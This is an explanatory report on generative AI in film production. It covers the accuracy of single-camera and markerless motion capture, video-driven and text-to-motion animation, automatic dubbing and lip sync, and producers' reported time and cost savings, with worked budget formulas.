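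Motion capture from a single camera has improved quickly but can still produce large errors. On EMDB-2, the 2024 method TRAM had an error of 222 mm, compared with 154 mm for *GravHMR*. The broadcast test was much harder, with cameras moving six to eight times as fast as in two standard collections. The four rival methods had errors of 680 to 1,160 mm on this test, measured against an estimate made from a fixed camera in the hall. The correction that helped with fast cameras slightly increased the error on slower footage, from 389 to 415 mm.

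Difficult poses affect accuracy as much as camera movement does. Yang and colleagues measured the share of body points that SAM 3D Body placed correctly, averaged over several tolerances. It scored 91 per cent on varied body shapes, 78 per cent on upside-down bodies and 62 per cent when the lower body was out of the frame. An older system scored 46 per cent on upside-down bodies. Using several cameras does not remove the problem entirely. *Validations and applications of markerless motion capture using OpenCap* describes a test in which the phone-based system OpenCap made its largest errors when one part of the body hid another.

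How an error looks depends on the shot. If an actor 1.75 meters tall fills a frame 1,080 pixels high, an error of 55 mm covers 34 pixels. If he takes up a fifth of the height, it covers 7. A steady error of that size looks like a slightly different posture, because the audience has nothing to compare it with. It becomes visible when one character grabs another's sleeve and her fingers close on the air beside it. An error that builds up to 15 cm in a few seconds makes a standing man appear to slide, and one of 47 cm could put him over the edge of a platform. *GravHMR* includes an extreme case, a skateboarder whose body hardly moved within the frame. The software it builds on left him near his starting point, with an average error of 17.3 meters, and the new method reduced this to 1.3 meters.

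Based on these figures, one camera should be enough for the pedestrians at the back of the platform, while the quarrel needs several cameras or extensive repair. A performer still has to act out both. A stunt performer still has to do the fall, though perhaps onto a mat in a rehearsal room, filmed by four phones. Nobody has to place markers or clean up their data, but someone must still calibrate the cameras if there are several. Animators still have to retarget the motion and repair hands, feet and contact.

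### From a driving video to a finished picture

All these methods produce a skeleton that an animator can edit. Some newer models skip the skeleton and generate the finished shot from a picture of a character and a driving video that the user supplies.

*Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) compares three ways to transfer a performer's movement from video to a generated character. Many systems first extract a stick figure or body model and generate the character around it. Any mistake in the extraction carries over, and the character can lose its own appearance if the performer has a very different build. Other systems compress the movement into a learned code, which loses small expressions and finger movements. Wan-Animate-2, from Alibaba, feeds the performer's video directly into a diffusion model. The model generates each frame using the matching frame of that video, which takes far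 less computation than comparing every frame with every other.

Training such a model requires pairs of videos in which two different characters make exactly the same movements. Such pairs are rare in real footage, so Alibaba generated them with its earlier model, *Wan-Animate* (2025). That model can also replace the person in the driving video with a generated character. An actor could therefore play the brother on a real platform without appearing in the finished shot.

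The developers test these models by asking people which clips they prefer, not by measuring errors in millimeters. For the *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou had people compare 150 clips from its model with rivals' clips and rate each one better, the same or worse. The score is the number of "better" and "same" ratings divided by the number of "worse" and "same" ratings, so 1 is a draw. Against ByteDance's Dreamina, Kling scored 3.44 overall and 3.33 for visual quality but only 1.05 for the accuracy of body movement. Viewers evidently preferred how Kling's clips looked but found the movement about equally accurate. Against Runway's Act-Two, Kling also won on movement, scoring 3.32. In Alibaba's own blind test, most participants rated Wan-Animate-2 and Kling as equal. Neither company's test measures exact position or timing, such as whether a hand reaches a sleeve on the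 right frame.

The performer still has a role, which now includes facial and finger movement. Capture technicians are not needed, because a phone is enough to record the performance. The animator loses the most control, because the output has no joints to adjust. If an arm is wrong, the animator must generate the shot again, paint over it or ask for another take. Wan-Animate-2 does let users change the camera angle with text, and its training data includes 48 viewpoints. The driving video for a fall could come from a stunt performer or from old footage of someone else falling.

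### Motion from a written description

Text-to-motion models generate movement from a written description, such as "a man stumbles backward and falls", and need no performer at the time of use. In *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, a language model rewrites the description and estimates how long the movement should last. A second model then generates the motion by flow matching, a method many video generators also use.

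The output is a skeleton, described in each frame by 201 numbers: 3 for the body's position, 6 for its orientation, 6 for the rotation of each of 21 joints and 3 for the position of each of 22 joints. An animator can edit the skeleton's motion and transfer it to any character, which a generated video does not allow. But the skeleton has no fingers or face, and the training clips lasted 12 seconds at most. Tencent's paper lists sliding feet among the common faults of such models. *OpenT2M* (2026) adds that they perform poorly on descriptions unlike those in their training data, and attributes this to small, uniform datasets.

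The most likely use is for movement that matters little to the director, such as people crossing a platform. A production could create this without a performer or a capture session, though an animator would still choose among the results, join them and add the hand movements. A quarrel is much harder to produce this way because so much depends on its timing.

### Whose movement it is

When a stunt performer's video is used to animate a picture of an actor, the definition of a digital replica covers the actor, because viewers can identify him. It fits the stunt performer poorly, even though every movement is his. Kling's model also separates movement from the performer's build, so an adult's movements can animate a child or an animal. Little then remains of the performer except timing and gesture. Video game performers, who often work in capture suits, have bargained for their own AI terms.

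Text-to-motion models learn movement from many people. Tencent started with 12 million video clips, selected those that showed people and extracted their movements with software called GVHMR. It added about 500 hours of motion capture and animation by professional artists. After filtering, it had more than 3,000 hours, of which about 400 were high-quality studio or hand-made motion. Most of the training data came from people filmed for other reasons, but the studio and hand-made motion had a greater influence on quality because Tencent used it for the final round of supervised training. The motion extracted from video was rougher. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, GVHMR had an error of 276 mm on handheld footage.

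Researchers are turning to video because studio motion capture data is scarce. According to *RoMo* (2026), the most widely used text-to-motion dataset, HumanML3D, comes from a motion capture archive. *RoMo* offers a larger alternative with 820,000 clips. *Movens-Zero* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, extracted 15 million movement sequences from raw internet videos.

Some people know that they are supplying data. Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues recorded about an hour of nine people dancing bachata, West Coast Swing, breakdance and ballroom, and released it as a dataset. Meta's sources included licensed stock photographs and studio recordings, and trained annotators corrected joints by hand. Chien and colleagues took their clips of Korean pop dancers from publicly available broadcasts. They used the clips only for testing, but suggest that their method could collect training data from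 such footage. A dancer would have trouble finding her own steps in a dataset like that, because joint rotations don't include her face or name.

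## AI dubbing: new voices and altered lips

Automatic dubbing software transcribes the speech in a video, translates it and generates the translated speech in a synthetic voice. Some systems also alter the speaker's lip movements to match. Producers can use the synthetic voice or the altered lips alone, so a film advertised with "AI dubbing" may still have human voices or an unaltered picture.

### Amazon's system of 2020

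*From Speech-to-Speech Translation to Automatic Dubbing* (Federico, Enyedi and colleagues, 2020) divides professional dubbing into eight steps, from marking who speaks when to mixing the new voices into the soundtrack. The Amazon researchers' system automated most of these steps. Commercial products still follow the same sequence, according to *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026).

Speech recognition software first produces a transcript, and any word it gets wrong goes into the translation. Federico and colleagues avoided such errors in their tests by using transcripts made by people.

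The translation then has to be about as long as the original. The researchers sorted 150 million pairs of English and Italian sentences into three groups by the ratio of Italian to English length: below 0.95, from 0.95 to 1.05, and above 1.05. During training, they put a label for the group in front of each English sentence. Putting the "short" label in front of a new sentence then made the model produce a short translation. In their tests, the Italian averaged 0.97 times the length of the English.

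If the speaker pauses, the translation needs a pause at the same moment. The software gives each possible break a score:

score = e^(1 − |a − b| / a) · P

Here a and b are the lengths, in letters, of the original and translated phrases, and P is an estimate of how natural a pause would be at that point. For an original phrase of 20 letters, the first factor is about 2.2 if the translated phrase has 24 letters and 1.5 if it has 32. The software chooses the set of breaks with the best combined score.

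To synthesize speech, one network turns the text into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and another turns the spectrogram into sound. The 2020 system stretched or squeezed the spectrogram to fit the time available. It had only one male and one female Italian voice, so all the men in a video sounded alike. The researchers had trained the two voices on 10 and 37 hours of recordings, respectively.

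The last step is mixing. A network splits the original soundtrack into speech and everything else. The researchers trained it on artificial mixtures of clean speech and other sounds, so they knew the correct separation. The software then estimates how long echoes last in the original recording, adds a similar echo to the new voice and puts the background sound back. In the invented railway scene, this would preserve the sounds of the trains and the crowd.

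Fourteen volunteers, five of them Italian, rated the naturalness of 24 dubbed clips from 0 to 100. A version without length control or pause alignment scored about 47 with both groups. Adding those two features lowered the Italians' ratings by 11 points, and the Italians complained that the speech was too fast, too slow or uneven. The other listeners barely noticed a difference. Adding the background sound and echo then raised the non-Italians' ratings by 10 points, but the Italians' by only 1. Five Italians is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a producer who doesn't speak the language could easily approve a dub that sounds wrong to its intended audience.

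### A line that lasts 1.5 seconds

Suppose the sister on the platform shouts, "You never told me you'd sold the house." She speaks 9 syllables in 1.5 seconds. A literal Spanish translation, "Nunca me dijiste que habías vendido la casa", has 16 syllables.

Spanish speakers usually say more syllables per second than English speakers, which recovers some of the time. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *X-Dubbing*, estimate the duration of a translation with this formula when they prepare training examples:

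D̂ = D · (Nₜ / rₜ) / (Nₛ / rₛ)

D is the duration of the original line, and D̂ is the expected duration of the translation. Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of syllables in the original and the translation, and rₛ and rₜ are the average syllables per second in the two languages. If we assume, for illustration, that English averages 6 syllables per second and Spanish 7.5, the literal translation takes 1.5 · (16 / 7.5) / (9 / 6), or 2.13 seconds.

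| Spanish line | Syllables | Expected duration | Compared with 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nunca me dijiste que habías vendido la casa" (literal) | 16 | 2.13 s | 0.63 s too long |
| "Vendiste la casa sin avisarme" (You sold the house without letting me know) | 11 | 1.47 s | Fits |
| "Vendiste la casa" (You sold the house) | 6 | 0.80 s | 0.70 s too short |

If the brother answers after 0.4 seconds, the literal version is still playing when he starts to speak. To fit it into 1.5 seconds, the voice would have to speak 10.7 syllables a second, 42 per cent faster than the Spanish average. The 11-syllable version fits at a normal speed and loses only the emphasis of "never". The shortest version leaves out the accusation of secrecy and ends before the sister's lips stop moving.

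Even the version that fits does not match her lips. They close in the middle of the English line, on the "m" of "me", but the Spanish line needs them to close at the very start, because an initial "v" sounds like "b", and again near the end, on the "m" of "avisarme". *PS-TTS* (2026) distinguishes isochrony, which means matching the pauses and speed of the speech, from lip sync, which means matching the mouth movements.

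A human adapter would look for another wording, and a dubbing actor could rush one word and stretch another. Visual dubbing changes the sister's mouth to match the new line, but the line still has to fit in the time before her brother answers.

### What current systems do differently

Newer systems connect the stages more closely. *PS-TTS* predicts how long the synthetic speech will last and rewords the translation to bring its duration closer to that of the original speech.

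Choi and colleagues go further, but leave the picture unaltered. Their software first marks when the speaker is talking or silent. A language model then translates directly from the original audio and includes pause markers. A second model speaks the translation in a clone of the speaker's voice, using the original line as its sample, so nobody has to record for hours in a studio.

The speech model uses flow matching, as many video generators do, but turns random noise into a spectrogram instead of pictures. The length of the noise determines the length of the speech, so the new line can last exactly as long as the old one. Data on the speaker's mouth movements guide the timing within the line.

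The researchers also used the speech model's output to train the translation model. They generated several translations of each line, had the speech model speak each one, and scored the results for speaking speed, translation quality and match with the lips. They then trained the translation model to favor one translation over another if it was at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

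Visual dubbing changes the speaker's mouth movements after the new speech is ready. Many systems blank out the lower part of the face in each frame and have a generative model fill it in, using the new speech and other pictures of the same person. *JUST-DUB-IT* (2026) instead produces the new voice and mouth movements with a single model. The paper lists faults in earlier systems, such as speech and picture of different lengths, or movement that runs backward.

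Choi and colleagues give two reasons not to alter the picture when dubbing. New lip movements may not suit the speaker's head movements and gestures, and each language would need its own video. With an unaltered picture, a streaming service can send everyone the same video with a choice of soundtracks.

### Four arrangements and who works in each

| Arrangement | Example | Who works on the new version | Who is not needed |
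|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic dub | YouTube auto dubbing | Nobody, unless the video's creator reviews it | Translators, adapters, dubbing directors and actors, sound mixers |
| Machine dub that people correct | Prime Video's 2025 trial | Language specialists who check the result | Dubbing actors, and probably the director who would have cast and recorded them |
| Human dub with AI-altered lips | *Maxton Hall* on Prime Video | Translators, dubbing actors, sound and VFX staff | Few people, though adapters may have less lip matching to do |
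| Speaker's own voice, cloned into another language | Meta AI translations | Depends on whether people translate or check the words | The dubbing actor who would have voiced the part |

YouTube's dubbing is fully automatic and on by default for eligible creators. According to Google's *Use automatic dubbing*, creators can review a transcript before publication and delete a dub, but they cannot edit it. The dub may be mistranslated if the creator has set the wrong original language, and YouTube generates it again once the setting is corrected. YouTube excludes videos that are longer than 120 minutes or have speech too fast for a listenable dub. It dubs English into 20 languages, but most other languages only into English.

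Rijo reports that early dubs used stock voices that did not carry over the speaker's tone. YouTube has since added Expressive Speech, which imitates the original pitch and intonation, in eight languages. A feature that alters the speaker's lips is still experimental. Rijo adds that, as of October 2025, it worked only on 1080p video, which has about a quarter of the pixels of a 4K cinema frame.

Much of this work would probably never have gone to human dubbers, because a studio dub costs too much for someone who uploads a video every week. Large channels are the exception. YouTube ran a two-year trial of human-recorded soundtracks, and jobs recording such soundtracks are at risk.

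TechRadar dates the start of Prime Video's AI dubbing trial to 5 March 2025. The trial covered 12 licensed films and series, in English and Latin American Spanish. Amazon said that localization professionals, who adapt titles for other markets, would work with the AI "to ensure quality control". It mentioned no dubbing actors and did not say how many people checked each title or how much they could change. The extent of their role matters because correcting a mistranslated word is a much smaller job than writing and performing a new script.

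Amazon limited the trial to titles that "would not have been dubbed otherwise", so if that is right, dubbing actors lost no work. The anime dubs of late 2025 weaken that claim. Hodgkins, in *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish*, reports that Prime Video offered English and Latin American Spanish dubs labeled "AI beta" for *Banana Fish*, *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero*, and a Spanish one for *Vinland Saga*. *No Game, No Life Zero* already had an English dub with human actors, which the distributor Sentai Filmworks had shown in American cinemas in 2017. Prime Video's end credits still listed that cast, although viewers heard the synthetic voices.

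Several voice actors protested, and within days Prime Video removed the three English dubs and all the Spanish ones except the one for *Vinland Saga*. The Japanese publisher Kadokawa said it had not approved an AI dub of the film "in any form". Sentai said it had not known in advance. The "AI beta" label did not show whether a person had checked the dubs.

In September 2026, Prime Video released lip-synced English versions of the first two seasons of *Maxton Hall*, a German romance and its most-watched international original series. The third season follows on 9 December. Amazon says the technology matches the actors' lips to "human-dubbed audio". The company did not explain how much of the process is automated, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026). Stuff tried the result and called it "surprisingly accurate". Viewers have to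 choose it as a separate version of the series, an example of how altering lips requires a new video for each language.

Indian producers have used the same method for whole films. India has 22 official languages and hundreds of dialects, so a film needs dubbing to succeed nationwide, as Reuters' *AI is rewiring the world’s most prolific film industry* explains. The start-up NeuralGarage claims that its VisualDub software produced complete lip-synced versions of the Hindi film *Krishnavataram*, released in May 2026, in Tamil, Telugu and English, according to exchange4media's *NeuralGarage’s VisualDub enables lip-sync for multi-language theatrical films*. For the Telugu version of an earlier film shot in Hindi, the company also altered the lips of the actor Jr NTR, whose own language is Telugu.

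Audiences cannot always tell which part of a dub is synthetic. When the English trailer for the Hindi epic *Ramayana* appeared in August 2026, fans complained that the voices sounded like AI (Palat, *Ranbir Kapoor’s Ramayana English trailer*, 2026). The producer, Namit Malhotra, replied that people had performed the voices first and that software from the effects company DNEG had then adjusted the actors' mouths (Bollywood Hungama, *Ramayana English trailer*, 2026). The director, Nitesh Tiwari, repeated at the Los Angeles premiere that real artists had dubbed every voice (Hindustan Times, *Nitesh Tiwari clarifies AI is only used for lip-sync in Ramayana*, 2026).

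For the Swedish science-fiction film *Watch the Skies*, which reached American cinemas in May 2025, the original cast recorded their own lines in English, and software from the company Flawless altered their mouths to match. Viewers hear the actors' real voices rather than clones. *When AI Doesn’t Replace Jobs* (American Translators Association, 2025) presents the film as an example of what its title describes. That is true of the Swedish actors, who got extra recording work. English-speaking dubbing actors lost work only if the distributor would otherwise have commissioned an ordinary English dub instead of using subtitles.

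**Cloning the speaker's own voice.** Rijo reports that Meta's translation tool for short videos on Facebook and Instagram dubs them in a clone of the creator's voice and can also alter the lips. The tool is also fully automatic, so the arrangements can overlap. A film producer could instead have a translator and an adapter write the script, then use a clone of the star's voice to deliver it. The star would have to consent but would not need to learn the language or visit a studio. In countries such as Germany and Italy, the same actor often dubs a foreign star for decades, and this method would replace that actor most directly.

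A voice clone can still need a human performance. For *The Brutalist*, a recording of the editor speaking Hungarian was the model for changes to the lead actors' accents. Similar software can give a dubbing actor's delivery the star's voice, so the dubbing actor still works, but the audience no longer hears their voice.

### How good the results are

Choi and colleagues tested their system, X-Dubbing, by dubbing French talks into English. They compared it with an ordinary pipeline of separate translation and speech models and with earlier systems, including SeamlessExpressive and Hibiki.

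| Measure (higher is better) | X-Dubbing | Ordinary pipeline | SeamlessExpressive | Hibiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality, BLEU | 42.3 | 41.9 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Similarity to the original voice | 0.50 | – | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Clips with speech within 20% of the original duration | 97% | – | 71% | 75% |
| Overlap with the original pauses, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Automatic lip-sync score | 2.58 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
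| Automatic naturalness score | 3.75 | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| Raters: match with lips and timing, 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 3.13 | 2.58 | 2.64 |
| Raters: natural delivery, 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers applied it to a transcript of the generated speech, so mispronounced words also lower the score. Researchers measure voice similarity with the same cosine measure they use for faces. For the sister's 1.5-second line, the 20 per cent limit would allow 1.2 to 1.8 seconds of speech.

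The ordinary pipeline translated almost as well as X-Dubbing, so most of X-Dubbing's advantage is in timing. Its automatic lip-sync score is somewhat suspect, because the researchers used the same kind of network to guide the speech, choose training examples and grade the result. The human ratings are better evidence, though they come from only 15 people and 12 clips. Hibiki got the best automatic naturalness score, but the raters rated it lowest of these four systems. The automatic score predicts sound quality, while the raters considered pace, pauses and rhythm alongside the picture.

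Choi and colleagues also tested a method that generated several paraphrases of each translation and picked the one with the best combination of lip sync and estimated translation quality. Compared with the ordinary pipeline, it raised the lip-sync score from 1.61 to 2.30 but cut BLEU from 41.9 to 26.8. Part of that drop doesn't reflect worse translation, since BLEU penalizes a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Translating each phrase separately produced much better pauses, with an overlap of 0.58, and a BLEU score of 38.6.

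Tests of film dubbing show a similar conflict between clear pronunciation, voice similarity and lip sync. *InstructDubber* (2025) measures pronunciation by word error rate, the share of words that differ from the script when speech recognition software transcribes the dub. *UltraDub* (2026) reports that, in a comparison on a varied set of clips, *InstructDubber* had the lowest rate, 8.4 per cent, against 9.6 per cent for *UltraDub*. But *InstructDubber* scored only 0.24 for voice similarity and had much worse lip sync.

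### Arguments, songs, jokes and dialects

X-Dubbing's tests covered one visible speaker at a time, which leaves out most film scenes. Meta's tool handles two people only if they do not talk over each other, and YouTube (2026) advises creators to avoid overlapping speech. When one character interrupts another, the software has to separate two voices in one recording, assign each word to the right person and fit two translations into the same moment. A studio that dubs with human actors can record each actor separately.

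Emotion is harder to measure than timing. Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule* described the withdrawn dubs as lacking any emotion or convincing intonation in dramatic moments. Copying the original pitch helps convey a general mood such as anger, but it may stress the wrong word, because the important word can come at a different point in the translated sentence. Test clips can hide this problem if they show little emotion. *InstructDubber* did not measure emotion on GRID, a common collection of clips, because most of its expressions are neutral. LSE (2025), which describes a university project built around the film *The Champion*, argues that human dubbing also often strips away the emotional nuances of the original performance.

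A dubbed song has to fit the melody and rhyme as well as match the original's length and lip movements. YouTube does not dub videos that contain only music. The English version of *Ramayana* is 30 minutes shorter than the Hindi one, and Hindustan Times' *Why watch Bollywood without the songs* (2026) quotes a complaint about the missing songs. People voiced that dub, so the film-makers chose to make the cut, and it was not due to a failure of synthetic speech.

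Google warns of errors with idioms, proper nouns and jargon. A pun often has no literal translation, so an adapter has to invent a new joke that fits the same few seconds and perhaps an object on the screen. A translation model can suggest jokes too, but the usual scores would not measure whether a joke was funny, and it would lose BLEU points for departing from the reference translation.

Accents and dialects can also cause recognition errors, according to Google. Even with a perfect transcript, someone has to decide what should replace a regional accent, because a Glasgow accent has no exact equivalent in Spanish. A neutral voice removes clues to the character's class or home town, while a strong accent from one Spanish region may seem absurd on a Scottish character. A dubbing director usually makes that choice when casting. Banerjee reports in *‘Varanasi’* that the director SS Rajamouli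 has rejected AI for his film *Varanasi* and plans to audition 1,500 dubbing artists for versions in 50 languages.

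## Time and cost savings reported by producers

Many of the figures producers have given for savings from generative AI come from conversations with investors. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, gave several of the best-known figures on the company's earnings calls, where bank analysts ask how the technology will affect profits.

### Netflix's figures

In July 2025 an analyst asked whether generative AI would do more for Netflix's revenue or its costs, and Sarandos cited a scene of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* (Netflix, 2025). Netflix's innovation group Eyeline made the sequence with the show's creative team, and Sarandos said they finished it "10x faster" than they could have with traditional effects tools. He called it the first AI-generated footage in the final version of any Netflix original.

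Sarandos was comparing a real schedule with an estimated one, because nobody made the sequence the traditional way. He did not give the number of days, the size of the team or the length of the sequence. He gave no price, saying only that the cost would not have been feasible on the show's budget.

Finishing a job ten times faster does not necessarily cut its cost tenfold, because the cost also depends on how many people work on it. A job that would have taken ten artists 30 days requires 300 days of paid work. Finishing it in three days would require 12 days of paid work with four specialists, or 90 with 30 people.

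A year later Sarandos did give a cost figure, for *The American Experiment*, a documentary series about the United States. He said its 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced" footage took half the time and half the money of "previous options" (Netflix, 2026). He did not say what those options were, and conventional effects would cost a very different amount from a staged battle with hundreds of extras. "AI-enhanced" is also vague, since it could mean a battle generated entirely by AI or a filmed one with more soldiers added behind the actors.

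On the same day, Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that roughly 300 titles had used generative AI in 2026, mostly in post-production. Besides the documentary, it names *Glory*, from India, and *Brasil 70*, from Brazil. Artists on the three productions used AI for enlarged crowds, historical battles and establishing shots. The letter reports lower costs than with traditional methods but gives no amounts. This count doesn't measure how much AI each title used, so a series with one altered shot may count the same as one with 17 minutes of battles.

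Sarandos had hundreds of productions to choose from when he picked his example. Executives of a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so he probably did not invent the figures, but he had no reason to pick an average case.

Netflix also bought InterPositive, an AI company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck, in March 2026 for a reported price of up to $600 million, according to Gerut (2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck explains that his team filmed its own training footage on a soundstage. The resulting tools deal with missing shots, wrong lighting and backgrounds that need replacing. The announcement contains no estimate of savings, and in July Sarandos told investors that it was "early days".

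Netflix may spend as much as $20 billion on programming this year. To recover the $600 million purchase price over five years, the tools would have to save $120 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of that budget, plus whatever Netflix spends on engineers and computing. Savings of about 1 per cent could cover the purchase, so it is weak evidence that Netflix expects to save much more.

### From one task to a whole budget

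A large saving on one task can be a small saving on a film. Call the task's share of the original budget s, and suppose that the task becomes k times cheaper. The rest of the budget, 1 − s, stays the same, and the task now costs s/k. The total therefore falls by:

saving = s − s/k = s(1 − 1/k)

If effects shots make up 10 per cent of a budget and become ten times cheaper, the film costs 9 per cent less.

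| Share of the budget that AI affects | Twice as cheap | Ten times as cheap | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 60% |

Once AI has cut the cost of a task to a tenth, producers have little left to save on it and can save much more by extending AI to other parts of the budget.

For *The American Experiment*, k is 2, but Netflix has not published s. Gerut notes that the series has five episodes. If each lasts an hour, the 17 minutes of AI footage are 5.7 per cent of the running time. At an equal cost per minute, halving the cost of that footage would cut the series budget by 2.8 per cent. But a battle normally costs more to film than an interview. If the footage would have cost five times as much per minute as the rest when made without AI, its share of the budget would be 23 per cent and the saving 11.5 per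 cent. "Half the cost" could therefore mean a saving of about 3 per cent or 12 per cent on the series, depending on s.

The same calculation applies to motion capture. In the comparison by Cuevas-Velasquez and colleagues, the markerless method took about 26 hours of processing instead of 72, so k is about 2.8 if every hour costs the same. A film that spends 2 per cent of its budget on processing captured movement would then save 1.3 per cent of the whole budget.

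Sometimes a small AI task removes a much larger expense. Suppose the editor of the invented railway film finds that the quarrel lacks a close-up of the brother's hand. Filming it could mean rebuilding part of the platform and recalling the actors and crew for a day. If a tool can generate the close-up from existing footage, the producer avoids the whole day of filming, so s has to include everyone's wages and not just the cost of an effects shot. McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm*, an interview with two of the consultancy's partners, lists reshoots done in post-production among the overlooked uses of AI.

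The time saved on each job cannot simply be added together, because many jobs on a film overlap. Finishing the effects a month early does not bring the premiere forward if the composer still needs that month for the music.

### Shots that would otherwise have been left out

Sarandos said that AI had halved the cost of the 17 minutes in *The American Experiment* and had expanded the series in ways that were not feasible before. Both claims can be true if the older methods were available but too expensive, in which case Netflix gained 17 minutes of footage but saved no money.

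Suppose a series costs $10 million without its battle scenes, which would add $1 million by conventional methods or $500,000 with AI. A producer who would have paid for conventional battles spends $10.5 million with AI instead of $11 million, a saving of 4.5 per cent. A producer who would have left the battles out spends $10.5 million instead of $10 million, so viewers get a better series but the budget rises by 5 per cent.

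Netflix told shareholders that some productions would have had to leave out key shots and sequences without AI. It did not say how many of the 300 titles this applied to, so outsiders cannot work out what the program saves overall.

The price per minute of human dubbing is a valid baseline for savings only if someone would otherwise have paid for a human dub, which may not be true of most YouTube videos or the titles in Amazon's 2025 trial. *No Game, No Life Zero* already had an English dub, so the correct comparison is the price of using that dub.

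Screenwriters also use AI before a project has funding. The Oscar-nominated writers Paul Tamasy and Eric Johnson have used it to make sample scenes for pitching their projects, with the consent of the actors whose likenesses they used, according to Moneywise's *'They'll continue to pay'*. They said that doing this without AI would mean paying actors, storyboard artists and a small crew before anyone had financed the film. Some writers in their position would have hired a storyboard artist, and others would have pitched with only a script.

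### Advertisements without a shoot

Percentage savings can be much larger in advertising, because a generated commercial may need no cameras, actors or location. In June 2025, during the NBA basketball finals, the betting company Kalshi ran a commercial that the film-maker PJ Accetturo had generated with Google's Veo 3. He made it alone in two or three days for about $2,000. Accetturo put the saving at 95 per cent compared with a traditional commercial, which implies that one would have cost about $40,000.

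The spot suited the technology unusually well. It was a series of short, absurd scenes with different characters, so Accetturo did not need to keep one face the same from shot to shot. The invented coffee commercial, with one woman running for a train, would have been harder to make.

Coca-Cola's marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, said of the company's 2025 Christmas campaign that such work used to start a year in advance and now took about a month. About 100 people still worked on the campaign, roughly as many as on the company's earlier ones. Five AI specialists at the studio Silverside generated and refined more than 70,000 clips. Coca-Cola said the campaign was cheaper to make but did not publish the budget. A shorter schedule with the same number of people probably reduces the wage bill, but the size of the saving depends on how many days each person worked.

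People who sell AI video report the largest savings. Moneywise reports that companies such as WndrCo, backed by the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, can generate a 30-minute show for phones at a cost of up to $3,000, compared with up to $300,000 with human actors. Lucas Vandenberg, whose agency makes AI video for more than 220 brands, told Moneywise that this hundredfold difference also holds in advertising.

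Both prices are upper limits, so they don't indicate what a typical show costs by either method. At the union's film minimum of $1,283 a day, a budget of $3,000 would cover two actors for one day, with $434 left for everything else. The producer saves 99 per cent mainly by doing without a cast and crew, which is possible only if the audience accepts the result.

Malik Lindharth, who runs the AI consultancy AutoCore AI, told Moneywise that studios report saving up to 90 per cent per project on productions with synthetic actors, but he named no studio. He said the savings come from background performers, minor reshoots, versions for foreign markets and brand spokespeople. Even if AI made all of these free, they would have to make up at least 90 per cent of the budget to save that much. They could in an advertisement where a spokesperson talks to the camera, but not in an ordinary film drama.

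Lindharth also said that a single crowd used to cost six figures in casting, transport, wardrobe and expenses. At the union minimum, wages for a hundred extras pass $100,000 on the fifth day, and a large crowd in period costume could reach that total much sooner. His figure is plausible for a big historical film but far too high for a small scene like the one with five people waiting behind the woman with the coffee.

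Most of the saving from avatar services such as Synthesia and HeyGen comes from making many versions of an ad, because the advertiser doesn't have to book an actress and crew again each time the price in the ad changes. If the advertiser knows all the prices in advance, the actress can record them on the original shooting day, and the avatar saves much less.

### Rejected clips, repairs and legal checks

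The price of generating one clip is a poor guide to the price of a finished shot. The cost of a finished shot is roughly:

C = (g + r) / p + f

Here g is the price of one attempt, r is the cost of the reviewer's time for that attempt, p is the chance that the clip is usable, and f is the cost of repairs and legal checks on the chosen clip.

Accetturo needed 300 to 400 attempts to get 15 usable clips, a success rate of about 4 to 5 per cent. As an illustration, if each attempt costs $2 to generate and takes two minutes to review by an editor who earns $60 an hour, the total is $4 per attempt. At a 5 per cent success rate, a usable clip costs $80. If an artist who also earns $60 an hour then spends three hours repairing it, the finished shot costs $260, including $180 for repairs.

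Newer models succeed more often. In ByteDance's tests, 51 per cent of Seedance 2.0's clips scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the prompt. At that rate, a usable clip in this example would cost about $8, and the finished shot $188. A tenfold rise in the success rate would reduce the cost of the shot by only 28 per cent, unless the clips also needed fewer repairs.

Reviewing clips takes time even when the software is cheap. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 clips for Coca-Cola would take one person 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. In his statements about *El Eternauta* and *The American Experiment*, Sarandos does not say whether the savings account for rejected clips.

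A producer can also save money by leaving faults in the picture. *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some viewers complained about AI imagery after early screenings of Fincher's Netflix film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*. The film-maker and critic Patrick Tomasso listed faces that changed in the middle of a scene, odd physics and garbled fine lines. He was judging by eye, and some of these faults may have other causes. But if he is right, a fair cost comparison would either include the cost of fixing the shots or use equally flawed conventional work.

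Legal work also takes time. After the *El Eternauta* announcement, Netflix published guidelines and a risk assessment for generative AI, according to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings*. Film-makers have to tell the company early if generated material will appear on screen. Someone then has to check, for example, whether a generated face resembles a real person or whether a performer has agreed to the use of a replica. These checks take about as long for a two-second shot as for a long one, so they take up a larger share of the time on small jobs.

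### Estimates of 30 per cent

Jamie Vickers, one of the two partners interviewed by McKinsey, predicts that studios that use AI well will be able to make equivalent films and programs with around 30 per cent less effort. The bank Morgan Stanley has also estimated savings of as much as 30 per cent for film and television. Turning the budget formula around shows what such a figure requires:

s = saving / (1 − 1/k)

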